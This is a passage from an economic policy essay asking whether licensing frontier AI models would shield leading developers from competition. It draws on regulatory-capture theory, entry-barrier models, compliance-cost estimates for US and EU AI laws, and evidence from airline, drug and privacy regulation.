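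Smaller firms should also win concessions through politics, as the small oil refiners did. The thresholds in Anthropic's June framework and the FRONTIER Act, which spare smaller companies the heaviest duties, look like such concessions. Anthropic's thresholds would not spare a new laboratory with billions to spend, which is the rival a leading developer has most reason to fear.

| Account of regulation | What to expect from a frontier licence | What would count against it |
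|---|---|---|
| Stigler | The leading developers obtain a licence that keeps rivals out and raises their profits | They oppose the licence and lose to less organised groups, or entry continues as before and their profits fall |
| Peltzman's 1976 model | Partial protection, with concessions to customers and smaller firms, which shrinks when those groups gain political weight | Protection stays complete although customers are organised, or the rule does not respond when political support clearly shifts |
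| Becker | Wasteful requirements meet more resistance than cheaper ones that benefit the developers equally | An expensive test beats an equally protective cheap one, although those who pay for it are organised and know the difference |
| Public interest | Duties follow the danger of a model, whoever profits | The law burdens harmless rivals and spares dangerous models made by the leading developers |

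In a 1975 passage quoted by Carpenter, Stigler wrote that his theory would be contradicted if a group with larger benefits and lower costs of political action lost to one with smaller benefits and higher costs. Applying that test to an AI law requires identifying which groups have the most at stake and which can organise at the lowest cost before Congress votes. Otherwise, whichever group wins can be described afterwards as the stronger one. Andrei Shleifer, another contributor to the Lancieri collection, would add that a bad result need not have any interest group behind it. A drug regulator suffers when people die from a product it approved but seldom when they die waiting for one, so an agency may act too slowly even when no one is pressing it to.

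A regulator could approve established developers quickly without being captured. In a mathematical paper of 2004, Carpenter showed that even a neutral regulator would favour older firms, because it has more evidence about them and is less uncertain about what they will do next. He and his colleagues later found that this model fitted the behaviour of the Food and Drug Administration far better than Stigler's did. If an AI agency approved Anthropic's tenth model in a month and a newcomer's first in a year, both explanations would predict the difference. If the newcomer still waited longer after building up as long a record of tests and incidents as the established developer had, that would point to capture, because a neutral regulator should then treat the two alike.

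## Would compliance costs keep new AI developers out?

The fixed costs in Sacks's objection would keep a new developer out only if the law applied to that developer and the costs were large relative to its expected profit. Economists also disagree about whether a cost that every firm pays can be an entry barrier.

### When is a cost a barrier?

In *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), Joe Bain measured barriers to entry by how far established firms can, in the long run, keep their prices above the lowest achievable average cost without attracting new competitors. George Stigler defined barriers more narrowly, as costs that firms must bear to enter an industry but that firms already in it do not.

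Suppose every developer, new or established, has to spend $1 billion to train a competitive model. Stigler would find no barrier to entry, since everyone pays the same. Bain would find one if the expense left room for only a few firms, and those firms could charge more than their average cost without attracting a new competitor. The two would disagree in the same way about a safety test that every developer must pay for. A law that required the test for new models but exempted those already on sale would create a barrier under either definition.

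Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, sides with Bain, at least for antitrust cases, where the aim is to protect customers from high prices. In his example, demand is Q = 1 − P, production itself costs nothing, and each entrant must first pay a sunk cost *F*, which it cannot recover by leaving. If *N* firms join a single incumbent, each earns 1/(N + 2)² before that cost, so all *N* can profitably enter only if

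F < 1/(N + 2)²

This condition does not include what the incumbent once paid, so a monopolist can be safe from entry even where Stigler would find no barrier, and can face entry even where he would find a high one. "The leading developers have to pay for the tests too" is therefore a weak reply to Sacks, because a newcomer weighs the cost of the tests against its own prospects.

### Raising rivals' costs

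A firm can also use a cost it shares with its competitors to weaken them. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compare this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, while predatory pricing loses money now for an uncertain gain later. Raising rivals' costs also works even if the rivals stay in business, because a competitor with higher costs produces less. Salop and Scheffman list government regulation among the methods, and note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the firm behind it almost nothing.

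Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones that take its price as given. The dominant firm sells whatever customers want beyond what the fringe supplies:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here *x* is the dominant firm's output, *D* is total demand, *S* is the fringe's supply, and *a* is the strength of the cost-raising measure. As *a* increases, the fringe supplies less at any given price, and the dominant firm can sell its original output for more. The measure pays if

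Δp > ΔAC

where Δp is that increase in price and ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's own average cost. If a testing rule let a leading developer charge five cents more for each unit of output and added one cent to its average cost, it would gain four cents a unit. The gain shrinks if customers can easily do without the product, and disappears if they would all leave at the slightest price rise. Cheap models beyond the law's reach would limit it in the same way.

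An established company can benefit from a rule that raises its rivals' costs more than its own. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, cite Sharon Oster's example of American brand-name drug makers, which lobbied in the 1970s for regulation that would handicap producers of generics. Something similar could happen in frontier AI, because the leading developers already do some of what regulators ask. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares a draft of the European Union's code for general-purpose models with the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A law requiring a test adds little to the costs of a company that already runs it, but a newcomer can no longer save money by skipping it.

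### A market with room for five

Hviid and Olczak go further, showing that a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own fixed costs by as much as its rivals', or even by more. The following example shows the arithmetic, using illustrative amounts in billions of dollars.

Suppose each of *n* competing developers earns 100/(n + 1)² before fixed costs, and entering the market requires a setup cost of 2.5. Five developers would each earn 2.78, enough to cover the setup cost. With six, each would earn only 2.04, so a sixth would not enter. Now suppose every developer must also pay a compliance cost.

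| Compliance cost | Developers | Earnings of each before fixed costs | Fixed costs of each | Net profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.78 | 2.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 2.78 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

A compliance cost of 0.05, or $50 million, leaves five developers in the market. Each earns slightly less, and customers are unaffected. A cost of 0.5 would put all five at a loss, so one drops out. Each of the remaining four then earns more than three times its original net profit, even after paying the 0.5. The market drops from five developers to four when the compliance cost reaches about 0.28, which equals each developer's original net profit.

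Small compliance costs can therefore leave competition unchanged, and firms can gain from a rule they pay for. Hviid and Olczak prove that excluding rivals this way is profitable for a firm that stays in the market whenever profit per firm is a convex function of the number of firms, meaning that each departure helps the remaining firms more than the one before. Most standard models of competition among a few firms have this property. A firm that could set the compliance cost would keep raising it until no rivals were left. In the example, that takes a cost of about 8.6 and leaves the remaining firm with a profit of 13.9. However, a firm usually can't profit from a rule that raises its own cost per unit sold as much as its rivals'.

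Most of the survivors' gain comes from customers. Suppose demand is P = 10 − Q and there is no cost per unit, which is one case that produces these earnings. When the fifth developer leaves, the price rises by a fifth, customers lose 2.7, and the developers' combined profit rises by 2.6. The loss and gain nearly cancel, even before counting any benefit to safety, because the industry saves one setup cost. Schmalensee notes that markets like this can attract more firms than is efficient. The damage from entry-barrier capture may be largely a transfer of money from customers to developers, as one would expect from Sacks's complaint.

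The effect of the rule also depends on whether developers have already paid the setup cost. In the example, each developer is still deciding whether to pay it. If all five had already done so, a new compliance cost of 0.5 would drive nobody out, because each would earn 2.78 by staying open. All five would be 0.5 worse off and would have good reason to fight the rule. They would want the rule again if the market were growing. If earnings rose to 130/(n + 1)², a sixth developer would enter without the rule, and each of the six would earn 2.65 before the setup cost. With the rule, the sixth would stay out, and each of the five would have 3.11 left after paying for compliance.

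Frontier AI developers have already sunk a great deal of money, but they must keep paying for new models, and they expect the market to grow. A leading developer could plausibly gain from a costly rule if the cost is big enough to change a rival's decision.

### What a frontier model costs to train

Estimates of training cost vary tenfold for the same model, depending on what the estimator counts. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) describes several approaches. One spreads the purchase price of the hardware over its working life, assigns the final training run its share, and adds electricity. Another multiplies computing time by the rates cloud companies have charged to rent machines. A fuller estimate also includes research staff and experiments.

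*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites training costs of $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4, from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. It estimates that building the computing cluster cost roughly ten times as much as the training run for each model. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, estimates about €457 million for GPT-4, which includes the full purchase of chips and other hardware and a year of staff costs. The Future Society counts the full hardware purchase because, it argues, cloud companies often lack a cluster big enough for a leading model, so a developer may have to buy its own. A new developer would therefore face the higher figure only if it couldn't rent a large enough cluster.

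Costs have risen steeply since then. Cottier and colleagues cite Amodei, who said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year, and as much as ten billion within two more years. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation, uses a slower projection from the same research, with the first billion-dollar run by 2027. All of these figures are estimates and forecasts from 2023 to 2025, and the models of late 2026 may have cost more or less. The example's setup cost of $2.5 billion is at least a reasonable order of magnitude.

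At that price, training is the main barrier on Bain's definition, with or without a licensing law. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several, because training a model costs so much and running it costs so little. They expected intense competition among less capable, cheaper models. Compliance costs should therefore discourage the most entrants if they also apply to those cheaper models, which have many more potential developers.

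### The price of paperwork and testing

The Future Society made the most detailed estimate of how much an AI law would add to developers' costs. It looked at the cost of complying with Article 28b, a strict set of duties that the European Parliament proposed in 2023 and that the final AI Act did not adopt in that form. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, it assumed a developer would need five extra staff for three months, who would cost €362,500 at San Francisco salaries. It put an external evaluation at about €101,000, based on conversations with experts and a look at other regulated industries. Documentation and a quality management system would add €360,000, a figure derived from the European Commission's impact assessment.

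The total compliance cost is about €0.8 million. For a model trained with a hundred times as much computation, it rises only to about €1.4 million, while the investment in the model rises more than thirtyfold. Compliance therefore falls from 1.34 per cent of investment to 0.07 per cent. Sacks is right that such costs weigh more on smaller developers, nearly twenty times more in this case, but 1.34 per cent is still a small share of investment.

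The Future Society wanted strict rules and used the result to argue for them. It described its assumptions as conservative, and its salary assumptions were, but two other choices lowered the figure. It counted only the staff needed beyond the affected companies' existing safety-testing teams, whereas a newcomer may have to build such a team from nothing. It also compared the cost of compliance with the full purchase price of the hardware. If it had used the $41 million estimate for GPT-4's training run instead, the same compliance work would have come to about 2.5 per cent of the cost rather than 0.22 per cent, treating a euro as a dollar.

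Most of the figures for American rules come from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year in total across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, said this estimate was far too low. The head of a payments company that the rule was unlikely to cover told a trade publication that compliance could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year.

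Rinehart then asked language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours of work required. For the Commerce Department's rule, ChatGPT's first-year estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. He used a similar method in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) for the RAISE Act as it stood that June, when the bill still required regular outside audits and barred the release of "unreasonably" risky models. Those estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $395 an hour, the highest market rate Rinehart quotes for any kind of work, 2,810 hours would cost about $1.1 million.

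A language model's guess about a bill's compliance costs is weak evidence, and Rinehart calls his estimates "heroic". The official method is not much better. He cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, which found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

| Rule | Who made the estimate, and how | Estimated cost to a developer |
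|---|---|---|
| EU draft Article 28b, 2023 | The Future Society: salaries, interviews, comparable industries | About €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model |
| Proposed Commerce Department reporting rule | The department's own estimate, divided among 15 firms by Rinehart | 333 hours a year |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Rinehart, by asking language models | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year |
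| California's SB 53 | Official fiscal analysis covers the state's costs only | No known estimate |
| Illinois's SB 315 | None known | No known estimate |
| EU code for general-purpose models, 2025 | None in the code itself | Described only as a "significant investment" |

The gaps in the table are for laws already enacted. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers items such as the state's enforcement of whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, but does not estimate developers' compliance costs. The European code states that managing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, but gives no cost estimate. The same article cites an estimate by Germany's statistical office of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens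 job applicants, which have separate duties under the Act.

Unlike California's law, SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It is the first American law to do so, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees this as a shift from requiring developers to describe their safety practices to requiring them to show that those practices work. The audit requirement begins in January 2028, so there is no market price yet. The closest estimate is The Future Society's range of €101,000 to €410,000 for an external evaluation, but that is for testing a model, not auditing a company's compliance.

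Complying with three state laws should cost much less than three times what it costs to comply with one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the statutes similar enough to work as a single national standard. They differ in places. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York allows 72 hours to report an incident and California allows 15 days, but a developer that meets the shorter deadline meets both.

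Even if every estimate here is too low by a factor of ten, paperwork and testing would cost a frontier developer about $15 million. In the worked example, a cost of $50 million was too small to change the number of firms. These sums would deter a company that can raise billions of dollars for training only if it was already about to give up.

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect compliance costs to fall. They say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, but they agree that AI systems will be able to run many of the required evaluations, draft the reports and monitor for incidents. They suggest that a legislature could pass a law now that takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply, which would also reduce the advantage of large firms. The idea suits paperwork well, but they acknowledge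 that regulation can still be costly in other ways.

### Security, delay and legal uncertainty

O'Keefe and Frazier separate administrative costs, such as preparing documents, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. Substantive costs can be large. For nuclear plants, O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that quality-control requirements add 23 per cent to the price of concrete and 41 per cent to the price of steel.

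Security may be the nearest equivalent in AI. Anthropic's June framework would require a developer to secure its whole development environment against its own staff and outsiders, including well-resourced states that may try to steal its models, and to test those defences regularly. None of the estimates above includes this cost. Article 28b also required "appropriate" cybersecurity, but The Future Society costed only evaluations, documentation and quality management, so its claim to have found an upper bound doesn't hold. A leading developer with valuable secrets has already bought much of this protection, while a newcomer would have to buy it before earning anything. But a newcomer with a dangerous model is also a target for thieves, and the public needs that model protected just as much.

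Waiting for a regulatory review can cost far more than preparing the documents for it. Federal agencies must prepare an environmental impact statement before major projects, and O'Keefe and Frazier report that in 2014 the average statement took 1,675 days, more than four and a half years, and cost between $250,000 and $2 million. For a developer that has spent $2.5 billion on a model and pays 10 per cent a year for its capital, each month of waiting would cost about $21 million, many times the cost of the paperwork. A 180-day review, the period Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration in 1962, would cost about $123 million. A full year would cost $250 million, close to the point at which the example loses its fifth developer. These figures exclude lost sales, and a frontier model loses value quickly as better ones appear.

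An established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits for a license. A newcomer with a single model has no income during that time, and its investors may not keep funding it for a year. Delay therefore fits Salop and Scheffman's account of how firms benefit from raising rivals' costs better than any fee does.

The expected delay depends on the kind of rule. The state laws impose no delay. *Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator authorise training in advance, agree a list of requirements with the developer during training, and check the results before release. It lists the burden of regulation among its five main challenges. If a regulator could only block releases, most models would come out on time, but no developer could be sure that its own would.

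A vague licensing standard can deter investment in new laboratories because nobody can tell which results would lead the government to stop a release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which discusses requiring developers to submit a structured argument that a model is safe, argues that only a few well-resourced companies would be covered, and that they could bear both the compliance costs and the legal uncertainty. This is convincing for Google but less so for a company trying to grow to that size, because its investors can still put their money elsewhere.

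The state laws create little uncertainty of this kind. California caps the penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. California had also dropped the most expensive parts of SB 1047, an earlier bill. According to the law firm ZwillGen, these included safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, and fines set as a percentage of computing cost. The remaining rules are too light to be much of a barrier to entry, though critics of weak rules would say they accomplish little else.

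### Would the law reach small custom models?

VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks as writing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs "especially when their product is a single model family". He has a point about how such costs accumulate. If each model needs its own tests and documents, a company that builds 50 models for 50 clients would pay 50 times as much as a company that sells one model family. At The Future Society's lowest figure, the 50 models would cost about €41 million, which could put a small company out of business.

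Few small businesses will face compliance costs under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that these thresholds leave about five to eight companies under the California law. A smaller company that trained a model that large would still have some duties, since ZwillGen notes that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases one. But The Future Society put the investment behind a model of that size at nearly €2 billion in 2023.

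Fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own data, is less straightforward. Both states add the computation used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training. A company that spends 10²² FLOP adapting a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ to train has produced a model above the threshold, although it used only 1/20,000 as much computation as the original training. California avoids this absurd result by also considering how much computing power the developer itself has used. Different drafting could have covered such companies, and Rinehart read the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act as extending to models that others built on top of covered ones.

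Open-weight models get no general exemption from a threshold based on computation, so a company that trains one above the threshold has the same duties as a company that keeps its model private. Article 28b would have applied expressly to models under free and open-source licences. The businesses that download and adapt these models would mostly escape such duties, but they would have less to work with if legal risk led a large developer to stop releasing its models' parameters. This is a better argument for Sacks than the one about fixed costs, and it depends on what happens to the few companies that release large open-weight models.

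Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports that some start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them the burden of compliance. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* claims that state AI bills raise costs for small developers with no ties to the state concerned. The venture capital firm invests in such companies and lobbies for them, and its claim is about state AI bills in general, many of which don't concern frontier models. The burden could plausibly spread if corporate customers asked every supplier for the documents that the law requires only of the largest, but nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

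Sacks's claim about small custom models is therefore wrong under the current laws. Anthropic's proposed thresholds would also exempt most developers of these models.

### Firms near the line, and lines that move

A threshold can also discourage companies just below it from growing. The best evidence comes from France, where many labour rules, including the duty to set up a works council, apply to firms with 50 or more employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied the effects of these rules in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data from 1995 to 2007. They found that firms bunch just below the threshold and that the number of firms drops sharply at 50 employees. They estimated that the rules cost firms above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Workers lost most and large firms lost somewhat, while small firms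 gained because they paid lower wages without having to obey the rules.

A revenue threshold can favour small firms and still discourage them from growing, especially if crossing it is expensive. Suppose an AI company has revenue of $499 million and keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit. If crossing $500 million adds $1.5 million a year in paperwork costs, another $3 million of sales makes up for it, and hardly any company would hold back. If crossing brings a review that costs $125 million a year, the company needs another $250 million of sales. It might then stay below the threshold until it could grow well past it in one step, or sell itself to a larger developer that is already covered. Duties that start small and increase in steps would weaken this effect.

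A company can also stay just below a compute threshold by training a slightly weaker model. That may suit a firm with a modest product, but a newcomer that wants to compete with the leading developers must train at the frontier to get noticed.

Meanwhile, the same threshold covers more companies every year because computation keeps getting cheaper. In December 2023, The Future Society counted two models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also the EU's threshold. By July 2025, it would have covered about 33 models, according to interface, a European technology think tank. The EU code's drafters had wanted its safety chapter to cover between 5 and 15 providers at a time. One provider can have several models, so the overshoot is smaller than these figures suggest.

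Cheaper training also makes compliance a larger share of the total cost. By The Future Society's figures, compliance costs 0.42 per cent of the investment in a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. If hardware and energy became eight times cheaper while salaries and compliance costs stayed the same, the share would rise to about 1.5 per cent. A newcomer could probably afford that. The greater danger is that a law based on computation alone would come to apply to companies with far less money than those it was written for. A revenue or spending test prevents this, but it also exempts a poor company with a dangerous model.

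Legislatures can also change the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. A lower threshold could be justified on safety grounds, because better methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a model below today's threshold may become as dangerous as one above it used to be. In 2023, The Future Society argued for binding duties starting at 10²⁴ FLOP, a level only six companies had reached at the time. If a legislature adopted that threshold today without a revenue test, counted the original model's computation toward the total of anyone who fine-tuned it, and required a separate file for every model, Sacks's forecast about small custom models would come true. A leading developer that asked for those changes would need to show that the small models are dangerous.

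## What did licensing do to competition in other industries?

No government has licensed frontier models, so evidence on how licensing affects competition has to come from other industries. Airlines and drug makers could not sell without a licence. Privacy law and company registration are looser comparisons, but researchers have collected far more data on them.

### Forty years without a new trunk airline

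The Civil Aeronautics Board began in 1938 by confirming the existing routes of 16 airlines. Over the next four decades it refused nearly a hundred petitions for new service and admitted no new trunk carriers, the airlines that fly the main routes between large cities. Air travel grew enormously in that time, so a lack of customers can't explain the refusals.

The test for entry probably explains much of licensing's effect on airline competition. Applicants had to show that the public needed their service, which let airlines already on a route argue that it didn't. Even established airlines needed approval for new services and fare changes, and the reference publisher EBSCO notes that the proceedings were often long.

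In 1975 the Board tried relaxing its rules. According to the Library of Congress (2022), it let smaller charter airlines compete with the regulated carriers and let American Airlines discount its fares by up to 45 per cent. An airline would choose such a discount only if it expected the reduced fare to cover at least the cost of filling an extra seat. Congress considered the tests a success and passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978.

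The Airline Deregulation Act loosened licensing in stages. Applicants still had to be "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service, but they no longer had to prove a public need for it, according to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*. Airlines could also add one route a year without review. *The Deregulation of the U.S. Airline Passenger Industry* (Ellison, 1980) describes a phase-out over five and a half years, with the Civil Aeronautics Board due to close by 1985.

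New airlines entered, and fares fell significantly over the following decade, according to EBSCO. Some carriers bought more capacity than they could fill and ran into financial trouble. People Express, one of the entrants, stopped flying in 1986 because of competitive pressure from the big carriers, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Deregulation and Its Consequences*. Free entry let newcomers compete, but the established airlines kept advantages that did not come from the Board.

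The evidence that the Civil Aeronautics Board kept out competitors is very strong for evidence of its kind. The evidence on fares is weaker because it compares a single country before and after 1978, and fuel prices, aircraft and the wider economy also changed over that period.

While the Board controlled airline routes, a separate regulator certified that aircraft were safe, and Congress kept safety certification when it opened the routes to competition. Anthropic's June framework is modeled on the safety regulator, whereas the critics fear a regulator like the Board. The comparison with the Board would fit a law that made developers prove that the public needs another frontier model, but none of the current AI drafts would require this.

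### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Drug approval is closer to what advocates of AI licensing have in mind. Since 1938, American drug companies had needed to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress also required them to show that the drug worked. Sam Peltzman measured the effects of the 1962 requirement in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), three years before he published his general theory of regulation.

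Peltzman counted the drugs that companies introduced each year. Some were new chemical entities, which are drugs made of a single compound that nobody had sold before, and most of the others were new combinations of existing compounds.

| Years | New chemical entities per year | Other new drugs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
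| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

A sympathetic profile of Peltzman, Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), lists his other findings. The amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the share of drugs that didn't work. Weaker competition among drugs cost consumers an extra $50 million a year, and the sickness and death that missing drugs could have prevented had a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year.

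Policymakers received this work coldly, and economists debated it. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the study under the same title. Peltzman compared the same industry before and after the law, so other causes are hard to rule out. Thalidomide could have made companies and doctors more cautious even if Congress had done nothing, and new combinations had already fallen by about a third before the amendments passed. But new chemical entities had not declined before then, and a gradual shortage of ideas doesn't easily explain their sudden drop after 1962, so the law probably caused much of that drop.

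The estimate of net harm is less reliable than the count. If the amendments prevented one disaster on the scale of thalidomide every 30 years, eight years of data might not show the benefit. The same problem would affect any early evaluation of an AI licence meant to prevent rare catastrophes.

A fall in new drugs doesn't by itself show that established companies gained. Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the amendments reduced innovation more at small firms than at large ones, as Carpenter (2004) reports in *Protection without Capture*. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, likewise found innovation becoming more concentrated in large multinational companies, and considered regulation a major cause of the higher costs and risks of innovation. The established manufacturers had fought the law, yet they ended up with a larger share of drug innovation, which had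 become slower and more expensive.

### How an honest regulator favours incumbents

In Carpenter's model, a neutral regulator favours established firms because of the way it learns, even though no company has more political influence than another or makes safer products on average. The regulator cares about its reputation for protecting the public, and it can't repair that reputation by recalling a dangerous product, because the recall reveals the mistake. Delay gives it more evidence but annoys the people who want the product, so it approves a product only when the estimated danger is low enough that more evidence is no longer worth the wait.

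The regulator learns by watching tests. Let μ be the product's true danger and X(t) the harm observed by time *t*:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here *z* is random noise and σ measures how much of it there is. A dangerous product may look safe for a while by luck, and a safe one may look dangerous. If the regulator begins with uncertainty S₀ about the danger, measured as a variance, its uncertainty after time *t* is

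S(t) = 1 / (1/S₀ + t/σ²)

Testing shrinks the uncertainty, but slowly if the tests are noisy.

Part of a product's danger comes from the company that makes it, since some companies are more careful than others. The regulator can learn about this part from the company's earlier products. If *s* is the uncertainty about the product itself and the company has *M* approved products and none pending, then

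S₀ = s + 1/(1 + M)

Suppose that *s* is 1, σ² is 10 and time runs in months. The starting uncertainty, S₀, is 2 for a newcomer with no approved products and 1.1 for a company with nine. To reduce the uncertainty to 0.5, the regulator needs 15 months of tests on the newcomer's product and about 11 on the established company's. If σ² doubles, the gap grows from about four months to about eight. The approval date also depends on what the tests find, but on average the established company will wait less.

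Carpenter proves that when two products have identical test results, a regulator can approve the one from a familiar company before the one from an unknown company, even if the familiar company's safety record is somewhat worse than average. The regulator expects more danger from the familiar company but is more confident in that estimate. The advantage disappears if the company's record is bad enough.

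Companies that enter a market early have another advantage, because the regulator responds to pressure from patients who have no treatment. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures half of them. A second drug that cures 60 per cent would then cure 300 of the remaining 500, so it has less political support than the first did, and the regulator takes longer to review it. A big enough improvement reverses this. If the first drug cures 10 per cent and the second cures 90 per cent, the second would cure 810 of the remaining 900 patients, compared with 100 for the first.

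Stigler advised economists to infer a law's purpose from its results: "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Carpenter quotes a typical use of this advice, in which the economist W. Kip Viscusi wrote that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a workplace standard for cotton dust once they had paid to comply, presumably because the same expense would deter newcomers. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the firms obtained the standard or that officials wrote it for them.

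Incumbents' success is weak evidence of capture if an honest regulator would also favour them. Suppose someone thinks capture and honest regulation are equally likely, and expects incumbents to have an advantage with probability 95 per cent under capture and 90 per cent under honest regulation. Observing the advantage should raise their probability of capture from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent.

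Besides comparing firms with equally long records, Carpenter suggests looking at how well patients and producers are organised. Early entrants should gain more where patients are well organised if the regulator is honest, but producers' organisation should matter more if it is captured. Mary Olson's study of drugs approved between 1990 and 1992 found faster approvals for firms with more applications, more employees and more research spending. Carpenter counts this in favour of his account, but larger firms tend to have more of all three, so the finding doesn't clearly show whether the regulator had learned more about these firms or they had more influence over it.

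Carpenter's model doesn't rule out favouritism by drug regulators. It treats the flow of applications as given, although companies decide what to submit. Carpenter also shows that influence and learning can reinforce each other, because political influence adds to the benefit of arriving early. The result matters most for remedies, because removing a biased official would end favouritism but a newcomer would still lack a track record. Carpenter warns that even strictly insulating regulators from politics may not put large and small firms on equal terms.

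### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable on 25 May 2018, sets general rules for handling personal data. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's global revenue. The GDPR does not require a licence to launch an app or a website, so its effects on competition are evidence about compliance costs and legal risk, but not about waiting for approval.

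Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. Because the GDPR gave websites a reason to share less data, the researchers expected websites to drop some vendors, and wanted to know which ones. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between late May and early December 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which vendors each website contacted.

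| Change since just before the deadline | After one week | At the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Advertising vendors per website | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and Google and Facebook accounted for the rise in concentration. The increase did not depend on whether a website asked its visitors for consent, so the websites' own choices seem to have caused it. A website might prefer a large vendor because the vendor has a better product or seems more likely to comply with the law.

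If an AI law made businesses nervous about which models they used, they could move to the leading developers even if a smaller one could easily afford to comply. Calculations of a developer's own compliance costs miss this effect. Its size would depend on whether the law put any liability on customers. The current American drafts mainly place duties on developers.

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group, because the law also reached foreign companies serving people in the EU, and some websites changed how they treated visitors elsewhere too. Johnson and colleagues also had only one scan from before the deadline. They trust the immediate fall in vendor use because about three-quarters of it happened within two days of that deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret. Vendor use had been growing for years, so it might have been even higher by December without the law.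 Websites may also have noticed the lack of enforcement, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The study also measured only vendors' shares and did not cover their prices.

Websites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than those with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this was because fines depended on global revenue, so even a few European visitors could expose a website to a large fine. Anthropic's proposed penalties also scale with global revenue. They could lead a foreign developer with few American customers to leave the American market, which would reduce competition for the developers that stayed.

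Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared around the time GDPR took effect. In the year surrounding it, about 1.1 million more apps left than usual. New app arrivals fell by 47 per cent.

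About a third of the apps left, but they accounted for only about 3 per cent of use. The loss of new apps matters more, because developers can't easily predict which of their apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. From this, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the benefit to consumers would fall by about a third in the long run, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

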